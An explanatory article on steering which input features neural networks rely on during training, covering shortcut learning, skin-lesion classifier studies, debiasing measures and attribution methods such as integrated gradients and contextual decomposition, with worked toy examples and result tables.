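# Steering which features a neural network relies on during training

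## What it means for a network to rely on a feature

Feature steering is a way of training neural networks that changes how much they rely on particular properties of their input. For example, a dermatologist may know that a ragged outline is a reliable sign of skin cancer, but that a coloured patch beside the mole is there only because of how one research project took its photographs. Ordinary training does not use this knowledge, because it rewards only correct predictions. *Beyond Debiasing* (Blunk, Penzel and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for training that lowers the influence of features experts distrust and raises that of features they have validated. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) uses the same term for a different technique, which edits a trained language model while it runs.

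A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph of a mole, and returns a prediction. Developers train it on examples with known correct answers, called labels. The training loss measures how far the predictions fall from the labels. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. Regularisation is anything developers add to this procedure to favour some solutions over others, most often a penalty on large weights.

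A feature is a property of the input that can inform a prediction. It may be a single input variable, a region of an image, or a concept such as the asymmetry of a mole, which no single group of pixels contains. A network's reliance on a feature, also called the feature's relevance, is how much the feature influences the network's predictions. The ordinary loss depends only on predictions, so two networks that make the same predictions on the training examples have the same loss, even if they rely on different features.

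### Two copies of the same information

Let the label y equal a quantity z with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a model have two inputs, x1 and x2, that are both copies of z. The model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2. Its average squared error is (1 − w1 − w2)², which is zero whenever the weights add up to 1. The pairs (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (2, −1) all fit perfectly, and more data of this kind cannot distinguish them. When several features carry the same information about the label, as x1 and x2 do here, this is called redundancy.

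The pairs of weights give different errors when one input fails. Suppose a sensor breaks after training and x1 becomes random noise n, unrelated to z but with the same mean and variance. The prediction is now w1·n + w2·z. Since w2 = 1 − w1, the error is w1·(n − z), and its average square is 2·w1². Blunk and colleagues use the same replacement to measure reliance in their experiments. The more the error grows, the more the model relied on that input.

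| Weights (w1, w2) | Error in training | Error when x1 is noise | Error when x2 is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 8 | 2 |

A model that always answers 0 has an error of 1, so a model with a perfect training score can do worse in use than one that ignores its inputs. If x1 predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used, it is a type of feature called a shortcut.

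Here the training procedure determines which of the equally good pairs of weights the model learns. The loss has the same slope in w1 as in w2, so every step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and their difference stays fixed. Training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), while training that starts from (0.6, 0) ends at (0.8, 0.2). The scale of the inputs also affects the result. If x1 is 3z instead of z, training from zero ends with x1 supplying nine tenths of the prediction, although it carries no more information than x2. Adding a penalty to the loss can also favor one pair over the others.

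### Why some features win

Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, but a network can still rely almost entirely on one and ignore another. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that each stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST with a photograph of a car or truck from CIFAR-10. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. After training, the researchers shuffled one half at a time among the test images. Shuffling the digits made the networks' outputs random across the two classes. Shuffling the photographs left the outputs essentially unchanged in all four network designs, even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

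Networks can rely on a simple feature even when complex ones predict the label better, so the 100% accuracy that the digits allowed need not be why the networks relied on them. In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues built artificial data in which one simple feature predicted the label with 95% accuracy and several complex ones predicted it perfectly. They counted a feature as simpler if the boundary between the classes needed fewer straight pieces. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. When the researchers removed that feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%. This preference for simple features is called simplicity bias.

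Features can have advantages other than simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the training labels, from its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data from two hidden features, one of them the shortcut, and embedded each in a 100-number input at a chosen size. They counted a network as biased if it relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would. When the shortcut was 64 times larger in the input than the other feature, networks were biased toward it even though it was right 85% of the time and the other feature 90%. The bias was stronger in deeper networks.

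Linear models showed little of this bias. In the data of Hermann and colleagues, each feature had its own noise, so there was one best mixture of the features, and linear models came close to it. Scale had an effect in the two-copy example because different mixtures of the two copies fit the data equally well.

In images, availability can be as simple as the area an object covers. An image classifier relied more on a large coloured circle than on a smaller square that predicted the label better. On photographs of birds set against land or water, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the classifier more accurate on birds shown in the wrong habitat. Later work adds other forms of availability. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) links what networks learn first to variance. In a set of red and green digits, the difference in colour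 alone made up about a quarter of the variation in the data, and networks learned it first. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained on textures learn from a few coarse patterns of light and dark, even though the fine detail predicts better. They learn the fine detail once the coarse patterns are removed from the training images.

The likely mechanism is gradient starvation, a term coined in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). With the usual classification loss, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network already gives to the right class. The effect is therefore fifty times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. A feature that the network learns quickly pushes p towards 1 on every example that contains it, which leaves little signal for learning anything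 else. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues slightly shifted the points of a two-dimensional problem so that a straight line could separate the classes. This small change was enough to make the network learn only the horizontal axis. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisers made no difference.

The starvation is complete only if the shortcut never fails in training. If some examples contradict the shortcut, the same mechanism can instead push the network away from it. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that once a network has fully learned the shortcut, the examples that agree with it contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the exceptions make up a growing share. In capable models, this can be enough to overcome the bias. The stacked digits and photographs contained no exceptions, so nothing in training pushed the network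 to use the photographs in this way.

More data also changes which feature a network relies on, though not always for the better. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description's length is L + N·D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's mistakes. A complex rule gives a shorter description than a simple one when N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. If a rule for recognising digits takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a rule for recognising colour, but saves half a bit per image, the digit rule gives the shorter description above 20,000 images.

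Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured digits. They trained networks on data sets of many sizes and shuffled one feature at a time to see which ones the networks used. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. They also added a watermark that was hard to learn but highly predictive in training. With enough data, the networks switched from the digit's shape to the watermark, even though the shape would have remained predictive outside the training data. Collecting more examples of the same kind therefore cannot generally replace specifying which feature a network should use.

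It is less clear how far these results apply beyond constructed data. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews evidence that networks, including language models, learn simple statistics before complex ones. It adds that networks may actually favour frequent patterns, and learn simple ones first only because those are common in the data people collect. The choice can still change. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) returned to the digits and photographs with a procedure that removes the dominant directions of learning during training. Networks from later rounds of this procedure held much more information about the photographs than networks from early rounds.

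### What skin-lesion classifiers use

Medical experts have sometimes written down which features they trust. Dermatologists use the ABCD rule to tell melanoma from harmless moles in magnified images. The letters stand for asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures. The doctor counts the perpendicular axes across which the lesion is nearly symmetric (none, one or two), the border segments that end abruptly (out of eight), the colours present (out of six), and the kinds of structure visible inside the lesion, such as pigment networks and globules. A weighted total above a threshold points to melanoma.

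Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, asked whether successful classifiers use the same evidence. They retrained two published systems. The first has separate networks for melanoma and for seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth, and they tested nine versions of the melanoma network and six of the keratosis network. The second, a reduced form of the system that won a 2019 skin-lesion competition, has five networks that jointly choose among eight diagnoses. Counting each version separately, the two systems have 23 outputs.

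The team wrote programs to score most of the features. They scored the border as 4π times the lesion's area divided by the square of its perimeter, which is 1 for a circle and lower for more ragged outlines. They then used conditional independence tests to check whether each output still varied with the feature among lesions with the same true diagnosis. They ran three such tests and counted a feature as used when at least two agreed. As controls, they included four features with little or no medical information, such as the lesion's orientation in the picture. Only 2 of the 92 control results were positive, both for the image's number in the archive.

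The counts for the eight features of interest were these:

| Feature | Melanoma networks (of 9) | Keratosis networks (of 6) | Eight-diagnosis system (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Colour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Patient's age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Patient's sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Coloured patches | 9 | 5 | 8 |

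These counts for dermoscopic structures come from the paper's table of results, but its text gives 1 of 9 and 4 of 6. The results for these structures are also the hardest to interpret, because a test that detects any kind of dependence was positive for 20 of the 23 outputs, while a test for linear dependence was positive for only 4. Reimers and colleagues take this to mean that many structures make a lesion harder to classify without being evidence for any particular diagnosis.

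The melanoma networks thus used two of the four ABCD features consistently and colour only occasionally. The coloured patches influenced 22 of the 23 outputs. They come from a study of moles in children, and every lesion photographed beside one is benign, so a patch predicts a benign lesion in the archive even though it has no bearing on whether a mole is harmless. Reimers and colleagues also class age as a bias, though this case is less clear-cut because the risk of skin cancer does rise with age. The usual test scores did not show which features the networks used. In a supplement, Reimers and colleagues report that the melanoma networks ranked a random melanoma above a random other lesion 85% to 89% of the time.

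In a follow-up study, *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022) trained the same network design twice on more than 33,000 images of melanomas and moles. One run started from weights already trained on everyday photographs, the other from random weights. Both networks ended up using colour and all four bias features, but the pre-trained one relied more on the border, while the other learned to use dermoscopic structures. A second random start gave much the same result as the first. The starting weights therefore affected which medical evidence the network used. The pre-trained network was more accurate, but pre-training seemed to keep it from learning to use dermoscopic structures, which dermatologists value. Penzel and colleagues closed by asking whether training could enforce the use of features that experts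 have chosen.

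## How steering differs from removing bias

Penzel and colleagues left open whether training could make a network use the features that experts have chosen. Most research on controlling which features networks rely on has the narrower aim of removing the influence of a misleading feature, such as the coloured patches in the skin-lesion archive. This is called debiasing, and it is a special case of feature steering.

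### Three goals of debiasing

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which every example has one label for the correct answer and another for the misleading attribute. The two labels mostly go together in the training set but are unrelated in the test set. Researchers measure success on such data in three main ways.

**Accuracy on a shifted test** is the share of correct predictions on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Colored MNIST, a common example, is a set of red and green handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits below five from the rest, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong, so the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. In the version that Blunk and colleagues use, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in training and 50% in the shifted test. A network that relies on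 shape alone can therefore reach 75% on both, while one that relies on colour drops from 80% to 50%. Debiasing here lowers accuracy by five percentage points on data that resemble the training set. A standard debiasing method is invariant risk minimisation, which trains on data from several environments and looks for hidden features on which the same final classifier works best in every environment.

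**Worst-group accuracy** is a network's accuracy on the group of examples it classifies least accurately, with each group combining one label with one value of the shortcut. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a set of bird photographs called Waterbirds, in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. The standard remedy is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which lowers the loss of the group with the highest current loss. It works best with strong regularisation, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group. With early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%, while average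 accuracy fell to 93.2%.

Group DRO requires a group label for each training example. *UNMASK* (2026) lists successors that infer the groups from a model's errors. A method in *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reaches 91.1% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds without group labels.

**Independence from an attribute** means that predictions carry no information about the attribute beyond what the correct labels carry. The attribute may be a nuisance, such as a ruler in a photograph, or a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity. A standard method is adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the attribute from the first network's hidden layer, and the first network is trained to make that prediction fail. *Skin Deep Unlearning* applies such methods to surgical markings and rulers in pictures of moles.

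Fairness researchers define this goal in several ways, and *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) notes that no model can satisfy every definition at once. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group, while equalised odds requires the same rates of true and false positives. If 10% of older patients and 2% of younger ones have melanoma, a perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity.

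### What steering adds

None of these goals specifies which features the network should use instead. A feature-steering instruction specifies which features to discourage, which to encourage, and a target strength for each. Debiasing is the case with no encouraged features and a target strength of zero for every discouraged one.

A dermatologist might want the skin-lesion networks to stop relying on the coloured patches, keep some reliance on the patient's age, which is a genuine risk factor, and rely more on the border and the dermoscopic structures.

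A shifted test cannot score the last two requests. As Blunk and colleagues point out, such a test implicitly fixes the target at total discouragement. They therefore measure prediction error on ordinary test data and compute the influence of each feature i separately:

influence(λ, i) = |Ei(λ) − E(λ)| / |Ei(0) − E(0)|

Here E is the error on ordinary test data and Ei is the error after noise has replaced feature i. The steering weight λ sets how much the steering goal counts relative to the prediction loss, so λ = 0 is ordinary training. An influence of 1 means steering changed nothing, 0 means the feature has lost all its influence, and a value above 1 means it has gained some.

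The model with two copies of the same information shows why both measures are necessary. Ordinary training from zero gives the weights (0.5, 0.5). Compared with that starting point, other pairs of weights score as follows:

| Weights (w1, w2) | Error on ordinary data | Error when x1 is noise | Influence of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
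| (0.75, 0.25) | 0 | 1.125 | 2.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If an expert wants to halve the weight of x1, the second row is exactly right, but the shifted test ranks it below the first. If the expert wants the model to rely on x1 alone, the shifted test ranks the correct result last.

Because x1 is redundant, encouraging the network to rely on it does not improve performance on ordinary data. It helps only if x2 fails, so the benefit depends on the expert correctly judging which feature will last.

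Encouraging a model to rely on a feature also has no natural limit. The weights (2, −1) fit the data just as well and give x1 an influence of 16, but they make the model fragile if either input fails. Debiasing has a natural limit because influence cannot fall below zero.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Removing a network's reliance on one shortcut does not necessarily make it rely on the feature that experts want. In experiments on ImageNet and the UrbanCars data set, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2023) found that methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others.

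*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives a small example in which removing one shortcut makes the model rely more on another. The label is 2·z1 + 2·z2 + 2·z3, and there are two shortcuts, s1 = z1 − 3·z2 and s2 = z1 − 3·z3. The only training example has z1 = 1 and z2 = z3 = 0, so both shortcuts equal 1 and the label is 2. Gradient descent from zero finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit this example, which are 2/3 each for z1, s1 and s2. Without s1, the weights of z1 and s2 rise to 1 each. Because s2 contains −3·z3, this moves the effective weight of z3 from −2 to −3, further from the correct value of 2.

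Khani and Liang observed the same effect in a network that predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick. Removing hair colour as a shortcut made the network less robust to whether the person was wearing earrings.

Giving more weight to unusual training examples can go wrong in a similar way. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues' textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a cat detector trained on pictures in which cats, dogs and humans often appear together. Giving extra weight to pictures of a cat with a dog but no human helps if the detector relies on humans to recognize cats, but hurts if it relies on dogs. The book also describes an ideal procedure that would list every feature a model uses, remove the misleading ones and add those it should use more, but notes that no general technique for this exists.

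### Reasons to encourage expert features

Blunk and colleagues expect that encouraging a network to use certain features will improve its predictions on new data and increase trust. They tested whether steering changes the relevance of features, but did not test for either benefit.

The first expectation rests on the idea that experts choose features whose link to the label stays the same across settings. Features that cause the outcome, rather than only accompany it, should be especially stable. The best-known test of this idea, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024), found evidence against it. The study compared models on 16 prediction tasks with tables of data about health, employment, education and other subjects. On every task, models that used all the available features were more accurate than models restricted to causal features, both in the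 original setting and in new ones. The restricted models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to a new setting.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the chosen causal features were unstable, while some of the non-causal features were stable. This defends the value of stability, but it also means that a feature's causal role was a poor guide to its stability. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) adds that restricting a model to features with guaranteed stability can exclude useful evidence. In its toy example of skin cancer, the link between a symptom and the disease may or may not change in a new setting. If the link holds, the symptom would still help predict the disease, but the restricted model ignores it.

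These results are mainly a reason not to use expert features alone. Encouraging a network to use expert features can leave its other features in place, so it doesn't necessarily have the same drawback, unless the steering is so strong that the encouraged features crowd out the rest.

Expert knowledge might also make up for a shortage of examples. Suppose the label is 2·z1 + 2·z2, but z2 is 0 in every training example. If training starts with all weights at zero, the weight of z2 stays at zero, because changing it never alters a prediction on those examples. In another example from Khani and Liang, the model also uses a shortcut s = z1 + α·z2, which gives z2 an effective weight of α. When α is between 0 and 4, this weight is closer than zero to the correct value of 2, so removing the shortcut raises the error.

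An expert could supply the missing information, but telling the network to rely more on z2 would not be enough. Relevance measures the size of a feature's influence, not its direction, so training could arrive at a weight of −2 as easily as 2. The expert must also specify whether z2 should raise or lower the output, or provide at least a few examples in which z2 varies.

Trust is a reason to steer a network even when steering doesn't improve accuracy. A dermatologist can look at a lesion's border and judge whether a prediction based on it makes sense, but would find it much harder to judge a prediction based on a statistical pattern in the pixels. The dermatologist's judgment helps only if the network uses the border.

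### When the preferred features are worse

People are widely thought to recognise objects mainly by shape, and several research groups have trained image classifiers to do the same. In *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification*, Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022) tested whether this helps classify magnified images of skin lesions. They used the large ISIC archive and the smaller D7P collection, each in a two-class version (melanoma or mole) and a version with more diagnoses.

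Their method splits an image into wave patterns. The phase of the waves, meaning their position, mostly carries edges and outlines, while the amplitude, meaning their strength, carries much of the colour. Shape-focused training keeps an image's phase and label but takes the amplitude from another image, so the network has to rely on the phase. The team also tried the reverse, keeping the amplitude and replacing the phase. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent:

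| Training | D7P, 2 classes | ISIC, 2 classes | D7P, 5 classes | ISIC, 8 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.01 | 88.45 | 69.13 | 85.93 |
| Shape-focused | 80.40 | 88.62 | 66.05 | 82.79 |
| Amplitude-focused | 82.42 | 89.23 | 67.43 | 84.18 |

Steering away from shape gave better results than steering towards it on all four tasks. It beat ordinary training on the two-class tasks, but ordinary training did best on the tasks with more diagnoses. Only the gain on ISIC was statistically significant. The gain on D7P amounts to about one of the 273 test images.

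The study is a reason not to assume that a preference from everyday vision carries over to medicine. It is weaker evidence against the features of the ABCD rule, because only two of them, asymmetry and border, concern shape. Lucieri and colleagues also cite evidence that dermatologists rely more on an unconscious impression of the overall pattern than on step-by-step analysis. If so, experts may not write down all the features they use.

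Another experiment in the study, more encouraging for steering, took networks trained on ordinary images and retrained only the final layer on images reduced to texture, shape or colour. This recovered the use of all three features to a fair degree in the two-class ISIC networks, but only the use of colour in the two-class D7P networks. A network's hidden layers can therefore contain a feature that its predictions do not use, and steering may then only have to change the final layer.

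### Using unstable features safely

Discouraged features can also carry useful information. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, call a feature stable if its link to the label is the same in every environment, and unstable otherwise. In one of their artificial data sets, a stable feature predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. An unstable one is correct 95% or 70% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training relies on the unstable feature and gets 9.9% accuracy in the test environment, while invariant risk minimisation does not use it and gets 74.9%. But the unstable feature is still informative there. The data set has only two labels, so predicting the opposite of what the feature indicates would be correct 90% of the time.

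The difficulty is to discover the reversal without any correct labels from the new environment. Eastwood and colleagues solve it in three steps:

1. A model that uses only the stable feature predicts labels for the new data. These pseudo-labels contain errors but are better than chance.
2. A second model learns to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable feature, and a formula corrects for their errors. If q is the predicted probability of a positive pseudo-label, and a0 and a1 are the pseudo-labels' accuracies on the two classes, the probability of a positive true label is (q + a0 − 1) / (a0 + a1 − 1).
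3. The method combines the two models by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the label's overall frequency, which would otherwise count twice.

For example, suppose the pseudo-labels are 75% accurate on both classes, and 30% of cases with a positive unstable feature receive a positive pseudo-label. The corrected probability is (0.3 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.1, so a positive value of the feature now predicts a negative label. The full method scored 89.2% on this data set. On a version of Colored MNIST with a similar reversal, it scored 88.1%, compared with 69.7% for invariant risk minimisation.

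The proof requires that the stable and unstable features be independent among examples with the same label. The method also needs unlabelled data from the new environment and a stable model with accurate probabilities. Gains were smaller on more realistic images, at two to three points on each of four picture styles, from photographs to sketches. On a set of medical images, all the methods performed about equally well after proper tuning.

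This is a reason not to erase every unstable feature from the hidden layers when steering, because a network that no longer represents colour cannot learn to reverse how it uses it. But a fixed partial reliance is not always justified either. If a network always gives colour a small positive weight, colour will still push its predictions the wrong way wherever its link to the label reverses. Partial reliance is safer for a feature such as age, if its link to the disease varies in strength between clinics but not in direction.

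## Measuring feature relevance inside the training loop

To steer a network, developers add a term to the loss that rises or falls with the network's reliance on chosen features. They calculate this term from an attribution, which is a number that estimates that reliance. The attribution must take little compute, because developers may have to calculate it at each of many thousands of training steps. It must also be differentiable, so that gradient descent can change the weights to raise or lower it.

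### Replacing a feature with noise

The most direct way to measure a network's reliance on a feature is to destroy the feature and see how much worse the predictions become. Blunk and colleagues do this with noise. Their influence score, from the previous section, divides the resulting increase in a steered network's error by the increase in an ordinarily trained network's error. If the noise raises the steered network's error from 0.2 to 0.5 and the ordinary network's error from 0.2 to 0.8, the influence is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

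This score is better suited to checking finished networks than to training them. It requires a second network trained without steering, and it is undefined if that network does not use the feature, because the denominator is then zero. It also requires replacing the feature, which is easy for an input variable but hard for the asymmetry of a mole.

The noise can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 2017) warn that a network's output may then change because the input is unusual rather than because the feature was important. For instance, in the model with two copies of the same information, x1 and x2 are always equal in the training data but almost never equal once noise has replaced one of them.

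### Input gradients

The simplest differentiable attribution is the input gradient, ∂f/∂xi, the rate at which the output f changes when the input xi changes slightly. In the linear model w1·x1 + w2·x2, the input gradients are the weights w1 and w2. In a deep network, the gradients differ from one example to the next. A single backward pass, the calculation that training already uses to adjust the weights, gives the gradients for all the inputs.

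Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise the input gradients of features that an expert has marked as irrelevant. For input d of example n, they add this term to the loss, multiplied by a steering weight:

(And · ∂/∂xnd Σk log ŷnk)²

A_nd is 1 if the expert has marked the input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k.

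Penalising an input gradient is more expensive than computing it, because gradient descent must differentiate something that is already a derivative. Take a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = v·s(u·x), where s is a smooth curve. Its input gradient is v·u·s′(ux). To reduce this by adjusting the weight u, training needs its derivative with respect to u:

v·s′(ux) + v·u·x·s″(ux)

The last term contains the second derivative of s. Many networks use ReLU instead of a smooth curve. ReLU(a) equals a if a is positive and 0 otherwise, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined. With ReLU, the penalty can change the network's slopes, but it gives no signal about where the kinks should be.

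Input gradients fail to show a feature's relevance where the output is flat, a problem called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. A network with a saturated output can therefore rely on a shortcut while the penalty on its input gradients is near zero.

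Saturation also makes input gradients a poor guide for encouraging a network to use particular features. Ross and colleagues considered enlarging the gradients of relevant inputs but decided against it because these gradients should often be small far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

Input gradients can still reveal which features a network relies on. Ross and colleagues combined flower measurements with breast tumour measurements so that either set could predict the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%, which shows that the network was using them. Input gradients revealed this reliance, whereas LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered copies of an example, identified only one important feature, from the tumour data.

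### Integrated and expected gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line. The line runs from a baseline x′, which represents the absence of information, to the actual input x:

IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα

In the flat example with a baseline of 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. The attributions of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

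The method needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per example. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work in which training with integrated gradients took up to 30 times as long as ordinary training. The results also depend on the baseline, which for images is usually a completely black picture. This makes xi − x′i zero for every black pixel, so black pixels never receive any attribution, even if the darkness of a mole led to the diagnosis.

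Erion and colleagues solve both problems with expected gradients, which uses the training data as baselines:

EGi(x) = average over x′ and α of (xi − x′i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi

Each draw takes a random training example as x′ and a random number between 0 and 1 as α. A single draw can be far off. In the flat example with x′ = 0, it gives 2 or 0 with equal probability. But the errors average out over many training steps, so one draw per example is enough. This adds only one gradient calculation per step, and the other examples in the same batch can serve as baselines. Penalising the result still requires second derivatives.

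Erion and colleagues compared the methods on 18 measures of how well each method finds the most important features in artificial data. Expected gradients came first on 17, usually just ahead of integrated gradients. Ordinary input gradients did much worse on most measures. On one typical measure, expected gradients scored 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67, input gradients 0.10 and random attributions 0.03.

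### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition splits a network's output into a part β that comes from a chosen feature or group of features, and a part γ that contains everything else. Researchers first developed it for networks that process text. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended it to other kinds, including image classifiers. At the input, β holds the chosen features and γ holds the rest. Each layer then updates both parts:

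- **Linear layers** multiply β and γ separately by the layer's weights W. They divide the layer's constant term, called the bias, in proportion to |Wβ| and |Wγ|.
- **ReLU layers** replace β with ReLU(β) and γ with ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β).
- **Max-pooling layers**, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, choose the largest value of β + γ and keep its two parts.

For example, the unit ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 3 when x1 = 3 and x2 = 1. The feature x1 contributes three quarters of the sum before the bias, so it is assigned three quarters of the bias of −1. This gives β = 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 for x1 and γ = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for x2, which add up to the output. ReLU leaves both parts unchanged here.

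One decomposition takes about as much computation as one forward pass, the ordinary calculation of a prediction. The decomposition contains no derivatives with respect to the inputs, so training can penalise β without computing second derivatives.

Contextual decomposition can also score groups of pixels, which helps when a feature depends on how pixels combine. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) gave each of the ten digits its own colour and inverted the colours in the test images. They penalised the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0% with contextual decomposition. It stayed at 0.2% with penalties on input gradients and rose only to 10.0%, the level of random guessing, with penalties on expected gradients.

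The rules for each layer are partly a matter of choice. Singh and colleagues changed their rules for biases and ReLU because an earlier version gave noisy and unrealistically large scores in deep image networks. The changes made little difference in smaller networks. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) describes the method as an approximation, because the contributions of different inputs interact in ways that no sum of separate parts can capture exactly.

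Researchers disagree about the cost. Rieger and colleagues describe their method as often orders of magnitude faster than recent gradient-based ones, but their own measurements on a small digit classifier show no such advantage:

| Penalty | Seconds per pass through the data | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 0.027 |
| Input gradients | 11.2 | 0.046 |
| Contextual decomposition | 17.1 | 0.068 |
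| Expected gradients | 17.8 | 0.046 |

Erion and colleagues repeated a skin-cancer experiment from the same paper and found that expected gradients was faster and needed less memory than contextual decomposition when they trained the whole network. They attribute the reported savings to a shortcut in the original experiment, which trained only the last layers and computed the earlier layers' outputs once in advance. Contextual decomposition is therefore a good choice for fine-tuning the last layers with a few groups of features, but it is impractical for scoring every pixel separately because each pixel needs its own pass.

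### Grad-CAM heatmaps

Grad-CAM estimates which regions of an image support a particular class. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers turn an image into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each map holds the strength of one learned pattern at each location. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute a weight ak for each map Ak and then combine the maps:

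ak = (1/Z) · Σij ∂y/∂Akij

heatmap = ReLU(Σk ak·Ak)

Here y is the network's score for the class, i and j give the location in the grid, and Z is the number of locations. The calculation takes one forward pass and a partial backward pass. In a common design the heatmap has only 14 × 14 cells, so it can show reliance on a region but not on fine detail. The final ReLU removes negative evidence, so a coloured patch that lowers the melanoma score would not appear in the melanoma heatmap, although it could appear in the one for benign lesions.

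Averaging the gradients can also highlight the wrong places. Suppose a single map has two cells, both with the value 1, and the class score is twice the first cell. The gradients are 2 and 0, so their average is 1 and the heatmap shows 1 in both cells, even though the second has no effect on the score. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduces HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gives 2 and 0. The paper proves that, for networks ending in a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM's heatmap reflects the locations the network used, which Grad-CAM does not guarantee.

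### Different scores for the same prediction

These methods can give different answers even for a very small network. Consider f = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2), which equals the smaller of the two inputs when neither is negative. It resembles a diagnosis that requires two symptoms at once. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, the output is 1. The scores below use zero as the baseline:

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
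| Input gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0 | 0 |
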